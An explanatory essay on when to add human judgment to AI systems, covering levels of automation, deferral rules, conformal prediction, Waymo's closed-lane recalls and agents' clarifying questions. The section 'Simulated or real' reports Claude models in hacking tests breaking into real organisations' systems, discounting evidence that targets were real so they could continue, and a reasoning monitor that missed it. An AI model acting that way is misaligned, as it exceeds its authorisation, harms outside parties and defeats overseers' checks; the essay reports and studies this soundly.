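# When to add human judgment to AI systems in complex and changing conditions, and how to build human–machine teams

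## What does it mean to put more human judgment into an AI system?

Human oversight is everything people do to monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system while it is in use. Some systems get very little, such as a spam filter that sorts mail without anyone looking. Software that reads X-rays, on the other hand, may only propose a finding, which a radiologist accepts or rejects. Putting more human judgment into a system means arranging some part of its work so that a person, like the radiologist, sees the relevant facts, weighs them and has the power to change what happens next.

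Engineers and psychologists in the field of human factors worked on this problem in aircraft, factories and control rooms long before modern AI. Their first solutions were fixed divisions of work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compiled a list of what each does better, which designers could use to assign jobs. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review of 181 documents, Bernabei and Costantino (2024) call this static allocation, meaning that the designer decides who does what and the division doesn't change afterward. Static allocation is less suitable when the work gets harder partway through, as it can for a pilot, an intensive care nurse, or anyone supervising an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out long tasks by taking actions such as sending email or editing code).

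Work can get harder because conditions are complex or because they are dynamic. Conditions are complex when many parts interact, so that a choice about one part alters the right choice about others. They are dynamic when they change during the task. A tax return for a couple with two jobs, a rented-out flat and a pension from abroad is complex, but the figures stay the same while someone works on them. Driving down an empty country road as fog comes in is dynamic but hardly complex. Work in an emergency ward on a bad night is both. A person with enough time and knowledge can often deal with complexity, but dynamic conditions leave less time to do so.

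### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is a system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it or makes the decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. A bank, for example, could hold each large transfer until a clerk releases it, send transfers while a clerk watches and can stop them, or send them all and check the records at the end of the month.

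Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who has lost track. *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies committee report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes people who are formally in charge of automation but have too little situation awareness to take over well. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The clerk with the stop button has an on-the-loop role but may be out of the loop in this sense after three quiet hours.

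These labels also don't specify what the person does. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that the person "in the loop" might set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a single transaction or inspect the finished product. The person has different information and a different workload in each role. Someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its commands, but if they have to check hundreds of commands, they may overlook an important one.

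### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt at a finer scale came from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, particularly the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. The list below paraphrases a 1987 version by Sheridan.

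| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the person on request |
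| 9 | Carries it out, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop. The step from 5 to 6 is probably the most important on the list, because an action that would wait for a distracted supervisor at level 5 goes ahead without a response at level 6. From level 7 upwards, much depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who hears about an irreversible action only after an agent has taken it has been notified but has no control over it.

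Some researchers object that the scale treats people and machines as interchangeable parts and fixes the division of labour between them. Others complain that it offers designers no guidance, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that its inventors never meant it to. The National Academies committee sides with the scale's defenders, who answer that levels can change from minute to minute and that they give a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". That seems right, but a single number for a whole system doesn't show which part of the work the person does.

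### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

A hospital system might use a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure up. A sensor in an artery measures the pressure (gathering), software works out whether it is falling and why (analysing) and selects a new dose (deciding), and a pump delivers the dose (acting). If the hospital requires a nurse to approve every change of dose, it adds human judgment only at the deciding stage. The nurse will probably notice if the software proposes ten times the usual amount. But if the sensor has come loose and reads low, the proposed dose will look sensible for that false reading, and the nurse will approve it.

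Different faults need a person at different stages. Somebody has to take a reading by hand to catch a loose sensor. A doctor has to look at the trend to catch a wrong explanation and recognise that the patient is bleeding and needs blood more than a higher dose. A nurse who handles the pump may spot that its line runs to the wrong vein. The instruction to "put a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it names the stage, which should depend on the error people most fear.

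The stages also differ in what automation does to the people who remain. The National Academies committee summarises a large body of experiments, mostly on simulated tasks:

- Systems that gather and combine information generally improve people's situation awareness and performance.
- Systems that recommend a decision help when the recommendation is correct and make people perform worse when it is wrong, because it pulls their judgment along with it.
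- Systems that carry out actions save effort on routine manual work if they are reliable, but they tend to leave people less aware of what is going on.

People are least involved when software handles a function from start to finish. The nurse's approval step comes at the point where a machine's suggestion most influences human judgment, so it adds less independent judgment than it appears to on the flow chart.

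The person at the chosen stage must also be able to exercise judgment. The National Academies committee reports that a NATO working group set five conditions for "meaningful human control". The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. A nurse who has eight seconds per approval and cannot see the sensor trace lacks at least two of these, regardless of hospital policy.

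### Overseeing a machine and teaming with it

Oversight runs only from people to the machine, whereas in a human–machine team, people and AI systems depend on each other's work towards a shared goal and adjust to each other. The National Academies committee treats this mutual dependence as the test of a team. An infantry soldier relies on a map, but the map is not a teammate. Several people who separately report to an officer and receive orders are not a team either.

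Automation has often worked poorly with people. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003), a NASA review, collects complaints from aviation. Researchers called some cockpit automation "strong" and "silent" because it acted with considerable authority and gave pilots little feedback about what it was doing. They called some of it "clumsy" because it reduced the crew's work when they had little to do and added more when they were already busy. The standard example is a co-pilot who has to reprogram the flight computer during descent, when they should be looking out for other aircraft.

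The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to call AI a "teammate". He doubts that designers can build machines that live up to the word, and expects users to be misled or disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it clear that the machine serves the person's goals. The National Academies committee acknowledges that the AI of 2021 fell well short of a good teammate but keeps the word, mainly because more capable machines need more coordination and because team members need not be equals. Armed forces, for example, have long worked with animals. The committee thinks humans should generally have authority over the AI, for both ethical and practical reasons. It therefore agrees with Shneiderman about who should be in charge, but disagrees with him about what the word "team" leads designers and users to expect.

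Good teamwork does not guarantee good oversight. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, start from the usual theory of teams, in which members who share a picture of the situation can coordinate and use regular updates to correct their differences. That theory assumes fairly stable teammates, but an AI agent can revise its plan midway, give fluent but weakly supported explanations, and behave differently after a software update that its user never heard about. Lou and colleagues conclude that shared awareness can exist alongside a real loss of oversight. For example, a user and an agent might agree on a plan in the morning. The agent then changes course several times, each progress report sounds reasonable, and by evening the work has gone somewhere the user would not have approved. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, but it gives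 a reason to check what an agent has done as well as whether everyone feels informed.

### Who starts the change

A system can operate at different levels at different times. The hospital pump could run at level 7 on a calm afternoon and at level 4 after surgery. Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change, during operation, how much an AI system may do without a person, whether a person or the system starts the change. Adaptive automation is the narrower case in which the system starts it in response to a signal, such as a run of human errors. An example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in US fighter aircraft, which takes over the controls when a crash into terrain is imminent. The National Academies committee notes that the system is credited with saving several lives and that it may also encourage complacency.

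Researchers call automation adaptable when the person starts the change, and Bernabei and Costantino call it hybrid when the authority to start the change can pass between person and machine. Usage is inconsistent, so readers have to check what each paper means. Bernabei and Costantino also use "adaptive automation" for every kind, and Prinzel applies it to systems in which the pilot and the machine share control over the change.

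Experiments mostly favour giving people a say in the changes. In some of the studies that Bernabei and Costantino review, operators who controlled the changes reported less workload and anxiety, and more confidence, than operators whose system made them automatically. In others, a hybrid arrangement did better than either. The National Academies committee cites a separate review with similar findings, though its author warned that the research base is small. However, an operator in serious trouble may be too busy to change the setting.

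### Two opposed rules

That catch was the starting point for adaptive automation. In 1988 the engineer William Rouse wrote that a machine should give more help as a task nears the point where a person could no longer perform it acceptably alone. Rouse thought the machine would often have to start the change, since the person who needs help is already overloaded. In Prinzel's account, the pilot keeps manual control until a task demands more than the pilot can manage, so automation increases when conditions get harder.

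Guidance on AI safety, by contrast, tends to call for more human involvement as conditions get harder. The National Academies committee, which included Rouse, concluded that for the foreseeable future AI would be inadequate to operate alone in many complex and novel situations, so people would have to manage it carefully. AI systems have improved enormously since 2021, but Zhu and Cai propose a related rule, which they call justified delegation, based on evidence up to August 2026. Under this rule, an agent may be allowed to do more only where there is evidence that it is competent, stays within its authority, leaves outcomes that others can check, and can return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. An agent should therefore have less freedom when conditions move outside the range that the evidence covers.

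The same event can trigger both rules. Suppose the patient on the blood-pressure pump suddenly starts to bleed while two other patients need the same nurse. The nurse is overloaded, so by Rouse's rule the pump should stop waiting for approvals. But the software has rarely handled this kind of bleeding, so by the safety rule it should stop changing doses without a doctor.

The rules conflict because they address different problems. Rouse's rule addresses a shortage of human capacity and depends on the machine being able to do the extra work. The safety rule addresses doubt about the machine and depends on a capable person being free. Rouse's rule works well when the ward is busy and the patient's condition is ordinary, and the safety rule works well when the ward is quiet and the condition is unusual. It is harder to choose between them when the ward is busy and the condition is unusual, and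 sudden changes tend to cause both at once.

Both camps have faced objections. The aviation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that the adaptive automation of the time could threaten the authority pilots need to be accountable for a flight's safety. The National Academies committee said that people must manage AI carefully, but added that 30 years of research show how much trouble people have monitoring complex automation.

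Dividing the task into stages eases the conflict somewhat. On the busy ward, software could gather more of the information and the pump could keep delivering the dose already set, while a doctor decides the one question that needs judgment, which is whether the patient is bleeding. The experiments on automation by stage give this some support, since help with information did people the least harm. But this approach works only if someone has time to answer. A pilot seconds from hitting the ground doesn't, so the collision avoidance system takes the controls.

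## Why do changing conditions make AI systems fail?

The safety rule that people should do more as conditions get harder is based on the claim that software becomes less dependable when the world around it changes. A system may encounter a situation unlike those in its training, follow a rule that doesn't fit the case, act on old information, or make a small mistake early in a long job and base later steps on it.

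### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples used to train and test an AI system and the situations in which it is later used. A program that learned to spot pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays may do worse at a hospital with a different make of scanner, even if the patients are much the same. The program learned patterns that held in the first hospital's images, but nothing in its training showed which of them would hold elsewhere.

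Sometimes a scene looks familiar but the right response has changed. An empty freeway lane is usually a good place to drive, but not when a road crew has closed it. The only sign of the closure may be a row of cones.

An AI agent that scores well on tests can still fail when conditions change. Zhu and Cai list distribution shift, changing interfaces and the permissions an agent holds on live systems among the things that published tests for AI agents typically miss. An agent might book flights perfectly on a test copy of an airline's website, then fail when the airline redesigns the real one.

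### Rules and goals that do not cover the case

Developers also give systems explicit rules and priorities, which they write with particular cases in mind. Suppose a shop lets its AI customer-service agent grant any refund under $50 without asking. That works well until a pricing error makes ten thousand customers eligible on the same morning. The rule still clearly applies, so the agent has no obvious reason to stop, although the owner never meant the rule for such a case.

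A rule can also cover only the start of a situation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported such a fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

### Stale information

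Every system that acts in the world relies on stored information about it, such as a map, a patient's record or a file that an agent read an hour ago. If that information is out of date, sound reasoning can lead to the wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that in April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA.

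Information can become outdated within seconds. Another Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most human drivers would assume that the officer was still there.

Checking more often helps, but a system cannot recheck everything before every step. It has to estimate which facts are likely to become outdated, and a sudden change can affect even those that seemed least likely to change.

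### Errors that compound

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
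| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A fall in the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99% would be hard to notice in any single step, but it cuts the success rate of a 100-step task from 90% to 37%. A modest change in conditions can therefore make long tasks fail much more often while short ones still seem to go well.

The calculation underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it can correct itself. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps correctly about 61% of the time if it repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, and about 90% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. Zhu and Cai describe work by Kwa and colleagues, who measure the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. That length has grown rapidly, which Kwa and colleagues attribute partly to models adapting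 better to their mistakes.

But an agent must notice a mistake to recover from it, and changed conditions also make mistakes harder to notice. An agent that acts on outdated information will use the same information to judge whether it has succeeded. Some actions, such as sending a confidential email, cannot be undone. Zhu and Cai found good evidence that agents can now take many more kinds of action, but weaker evidence that they recover well. Some of that weaker evidence comes only from test settings that researchers can reset. Real errors may also cluster rather than occur independently, which changes the odds again.

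### Strong models are still uneven

AI models that help to prove major theorems can still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and the researchers gave them to the models repeatedly.

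The five best models could answer every question, but not consistently. They answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when the best of several attempts counted. When a model had to be right every time, across repeats and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the best-of-several score and the every-time score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

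These figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The exam also poses one question at a time, without tools or a changing environment. Still, even the best models became somewhat less consistent on close variants of easy questions, which are about as mild a change as a system can meet. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, which is a concern for agents that navigate by looking at a screen.

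### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In spring 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into the zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger recalled, "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away."

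Waymo paused its freeway rides and issued a recall. It told NHTSA that the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a wrong priority, while the failure to recognise the zone looks like distribution shift. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect and avoid such zones, and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

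*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. It moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

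On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide while its cars kept running on city streets. The company then filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and on 30 November it still had no remedy except to keep them off freeways. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

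It is unclear whether any of the cars requested help. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff, as many did at once during a San Francisco blackout, but the DMV and Waymo statements carried by Associated Press and Claims Journal mention no such request. The causes Waymo gave in the spring suggest why a car might not have sent one. If the software failed to recognise a closure, or ranked another hazard higher, it might not have detected any need for help. The same passenger told The Washington Times that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, so a person watching might have seen signs of trouble, though this is only one rider's impression.

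### Simulated or real

Investigators know much more about what information the software had in a series of incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases from tests of its models' hacking skills. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left them online, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

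In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. On that account, the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment. It now thinks the models had considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, but found reasons to discount it because doing so let them continue the task.

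Researchers took the information that Claude Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed it piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely to conclude that they were looking at a real system. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of a task. When the researchers reran parts of the task with clearer signs, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

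Other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and assumed the exercise included it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised this, it went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

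Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack, and says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But its checks before release gave no warning. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within the permitted limits, so the testers also faced a distribution shift, between their checks and the conditions of the incidents.

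### Knowing and not knowing

An AI system may or may not detect that it is in a situation it can't handle well. Saying that it "knows" means only that an internal signal marks the situation as doubtful and can make the system slow down, stop or ask a person. Without such a signal, the system acts with its usual speed and confidence, and its reports are likely to sound normal.

A system can get help by asking only if it detects its own uncertainty and has somewhere to send the request, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked. When a system doesn't detect its uncertainty, the prompt to intervene has to come from outside. For example, a road crew can see a car among its cones even if the car's software hasn't detected a problem.

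Mythos 5 falls somewhere between the two. It had the evidence and could interpret it, but explained it away persuasively. Anthropic later tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning, and the program missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted that the surroundings were simulated. A human supervisor who read only the model's account might well have made the same mistake, so a person needs to see the evidence itself to catch this kind of error.

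### Could better models solve the problem first?

Better models and more training on rare cases may eliminate some failures under changing conditions faster than anyone could recruit and train human supervisors. Waymo's safety record is the best evidence for this view. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites company figures showing 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have about 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Handing more of the driving back to people would improve safety only if it prevented more crashes than it caused.

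A single software update can also teach a whole fleet, whereas one driver who learns to read an unusual closure doesn't pass that skill on to other drivers. Waymo finished its fix for police hand signals on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Anthropic's models have improved quickly too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that adding training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning.

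However, retraining may not fully fix a problem. Waymo trained its software on lane closures in June, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier update for school buses also failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. A developer can train on a rare case once somebody has recorded it, but the next closure may have a different layout, and some situations will be new to everyone.

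The crash record is also not enough to show whether the cars were safe around road crews. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they are not in the crash count, even though each put a car where people might be working. The record combines many kinds of driving, and a low overall rate can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

The case for relying on better software is therefore strong for ordinary city driving but weak, for now, for closed freeway lanes. Consistent with this, Waymo's taxis still drive themselves on city streets, while its freeway tests continue with trained specialists behind the wheel.

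## How can a system tell that it needs a person?

A system can determine when to refer a case to a person by comparing the likely harm from its mistakes with the burden of involving someone. In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this comparison for programs that sort things into categories, giving them a "reject option" that let them decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for two categories. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the program should answer only when one category is more than 80% likely.

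### The deferral rule

Someone has to deal with the cases a program declines, and that person can be wrong too. Adding the person's mistakes to Chow's rule gives a rule for deferral, which means leaving a particular decision to a person because the system is expected to do worse on it. The system should ask when

p_AI × L > p_H × L + c

Here p_AI is the chance that the system is wrong about this case, p_H is the chance that the person is wrong, L is the loss from an error, and c is the loss from asking, including the person's time and any harm from the delay.

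Suppose a bank loses $1,000 whenever it handles a suspicious payment wrongly. Referring a payment to a clerk costs $15, and the clerk gets 2% of such payments wrong, which adds an expected loss of $20. The system should therefore refer a payment when its own chance of error is above 3.5%, because its expected loss would then be more than the $35 total for a referral.

Now suppose criminals invent a new kind of fraud, which the clerk hasn't seen either, and the clerk's error rate rises to 10%. Asking now costs $115, so the system should ask only when its own chance of error is above 11.5%. A payment the system has a 6% chance of getting wrong would have gone to the clerk last week, but this week the system should handle it alone, even though the system has not improved.

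Dividing the rule by L gives p_AI > p_H + c/L. As the stakes L rise, the cost of asking adds less to the threshold, but the person's error rate p_H stays the same. If an error cost $100,000, the threshold would be 2.015% with the experienced clerk and 10.015% with the baffled one. High stakes alone therefore don't justify handing a decision to someone who is more likely than the AI to get it wrong.

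The rule also covers only two options, and both can be bad. If the system has an 11% chance of error on the new fraud, acting alone costs $110 and asking costs $115. Holding the payment until a fraud specialist is free might cost $50. A well-designed system therefore also compares the cost of a safe default, such as stopping or holding.

Different errors usually cause different losses. Missing a fraud, for example, may cost far more than blocking an honest customer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a form of Chow's rule that allows for this, in which the system declines to answer when the expected loss over the possible answers reaches the loss from declining.

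### Learning to defer

The deferral rule needs error probabilities for each case, because both people and machines find some cases harder than others. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a system on past cases that include the correct answer and the person's answer, so that it learns where it and the person each tend to be wrong. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a classifier picks an answer and a rejector determines whether to use that answer or pass the case to a person.

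A common training method treats "defer" as another possible answer and raises its score on cases that the person got right. With perfect estimates, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the system. This is the deferral rule with the cost of asking set to zero. For example, the system might keep a blurred X-ray if it has a 70% chance of reading it correctly and the radiologist has a 60% chance. It might hand over a clearer one if its chance is 90% and the radiologist's is 97%.

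Most of these systems assume that the person's skill stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. That raises false alarms from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy patients. Mou and colleagues built a system that also tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and defers to them less when their accuracy drops. It consistently beat the standard method on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the people in these tests were simulated. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also lets the set of available experts change. In one of its simulations, two experts gradually swapped specialities, and the system changed how many cases it sent to each.

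These methods deal with changes in the person better than with changes in the world. Mou and colleagues assume that the relation between an X-ray and the correct diagnosis stays fixed. That may be reasonable over one hospital shift, but not when a new disease or a new kind of fraud appears. Their system also gets feedback about the person only from cases that it deferred and somebody later verified. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that the radiologist has recovered.

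### Why confidence is misleading in new conditions

The system's error probability usually comes from a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that answers given with 95% confidence are correct about 95% of the time. Developers can test calibration on past cases, but a good result applies only to similar cases.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction: ambiguity, as when a shadow on an X-ray could equally be pneumonia or fluid, and novelty, when the case is unlike anything in the training data. Confidence scores are better at showing ambiguity than novelty, because a typical classifier divides 100% among the answers it knows, even if none of them fits. If a new scanner produces brighter images, and brightness happened to go with pneumonia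 in the training data, the classifier may label a healthy lung as pneumonia with 99% confidence.

A separate novelty detector can help by comparing each input with the training data before the classifier sees it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this kind of detector works with any classifier but often performs worse than one that also uses information from the classifier. The separate detector may hold back a scan that looks odd but is easy to read. It can also miss cases that look familiar but need a person, such as the closed freeway lanes in the Waymo case.

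Chow's rule depends heavily on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and cites later work in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far from the true values. In the bank example, a system that puts its chance of error at 1% when the real figure is 8% will never refer payments to the experienced clerk. It loses an average of $80 on each payment, when the clerk would have cost $35.

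### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction gets a guarantee from imperfect confidence scores. The system produces a set of plausible answers, and the method sizes that set to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose developers have 99 test cases with known answers. For each one, they record the system's confidence in the right answer, and they rank these figures from highest to lowest. If the 90th figure is 0.2, the system will keep every answer with a confidence of at least 0.2 in future cases. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the system keeps the right answer.

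*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied this to robots that take spoken or written instructions, in a system called KnowNo. A language model scores the possible next actions. The robot goes ahead if only one stays in the set, and asks a person to choose if several do. For example, if a robot is told to fetch "the cup", the model might give 0.55 to a blue cup and 0.38 to a red one. Both are above 0.2, so the robot asks. If the scores were 0.93 and 0.04, it would fetch the blue cup. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo consistently reached the success rates its users had chosen, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

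The guarantee holds only if the person gives correct help, and KnowNo's calibration didn't cover mistakes in the robot's vision or movements. The guarantee is also an average, so a 90% success rate could combine 98% on easy requests with 60% on hard ones.

Most importantly for changing conditions, the method assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. If developers calibrate a robot in tidy kitchens and then send it to a cluttered workshop, the 90% figure no longer applies, and the scores may not show this.

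Adaptive versions relax the assumption by adjusting the cut-off after each case. In one common scheme, the system keeps a setting for how often the right answer may fall outside the set. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1, so nine successes cancel out one miss. If conditions worsen and misses become more frequent, the sets grow and the robot asks for help more often.

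This keeps the long-run miss rate near the target even when conditions shift. But the system adjusts only after it has made mistakes, and it has to find out the right answer each time, including when it acted alone.

### When language-model agents ask

An AI agent often needs information from a person rather than a decision. Its instructions may be incomplete, and it can carry on once the person supplies what is missing. A question is worth asking if the answer would improve the result enough to justify the time and effort of asking and answering it.

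Suppose a user tells an assistant to book "the usual hotel", and the assistant is 70% sure which one that is. If a wrong booking costs $200 and answering a question takes $5 of the user's time, booking without asking has an expected loss of $60, so the assistant should ask. If cancellation is free and a correction takes $4 of the user's time, the expected loss is only $1.20, so the assistant should book without asking.

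Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison by listing possible meanings of a request, simulating the answers to a question, and estimating how much better it would do after each answer. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they reasoned more, so extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent better at noticing that it needs help.

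Coding agents such as Claude Code have a built-in tool for asking the user questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such a tool well. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A simulated colleague gave the missing fact only if the agent asked about it directly. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

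| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is strict because an agent had to find every missing fact to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts on the database tasks but completed only 39% of the tasks. The models tested are from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

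The GPT models rarely asked questions and filled the gaps with assumptions. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues score agents on both measures because an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps would wear out its user.

Agents also can't ask everything at the start. On a database task, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work.

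But an agent that waits too long to ask may have built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding a fact and supplying it at different points in a task. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the user's goal succeeded in at least one of three tries 40% of the time. This rate was 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths, and 39% at seven-tenths. Information about which data to use was less urgent, but agents that received it nine-tenths of the way through did worse than agents that never received it (25% against 33%). Some of these groups contained only a few tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

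Gulati and colleagues also recorded when three models chose to ask. Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Both averages are too late for questions about the goal.

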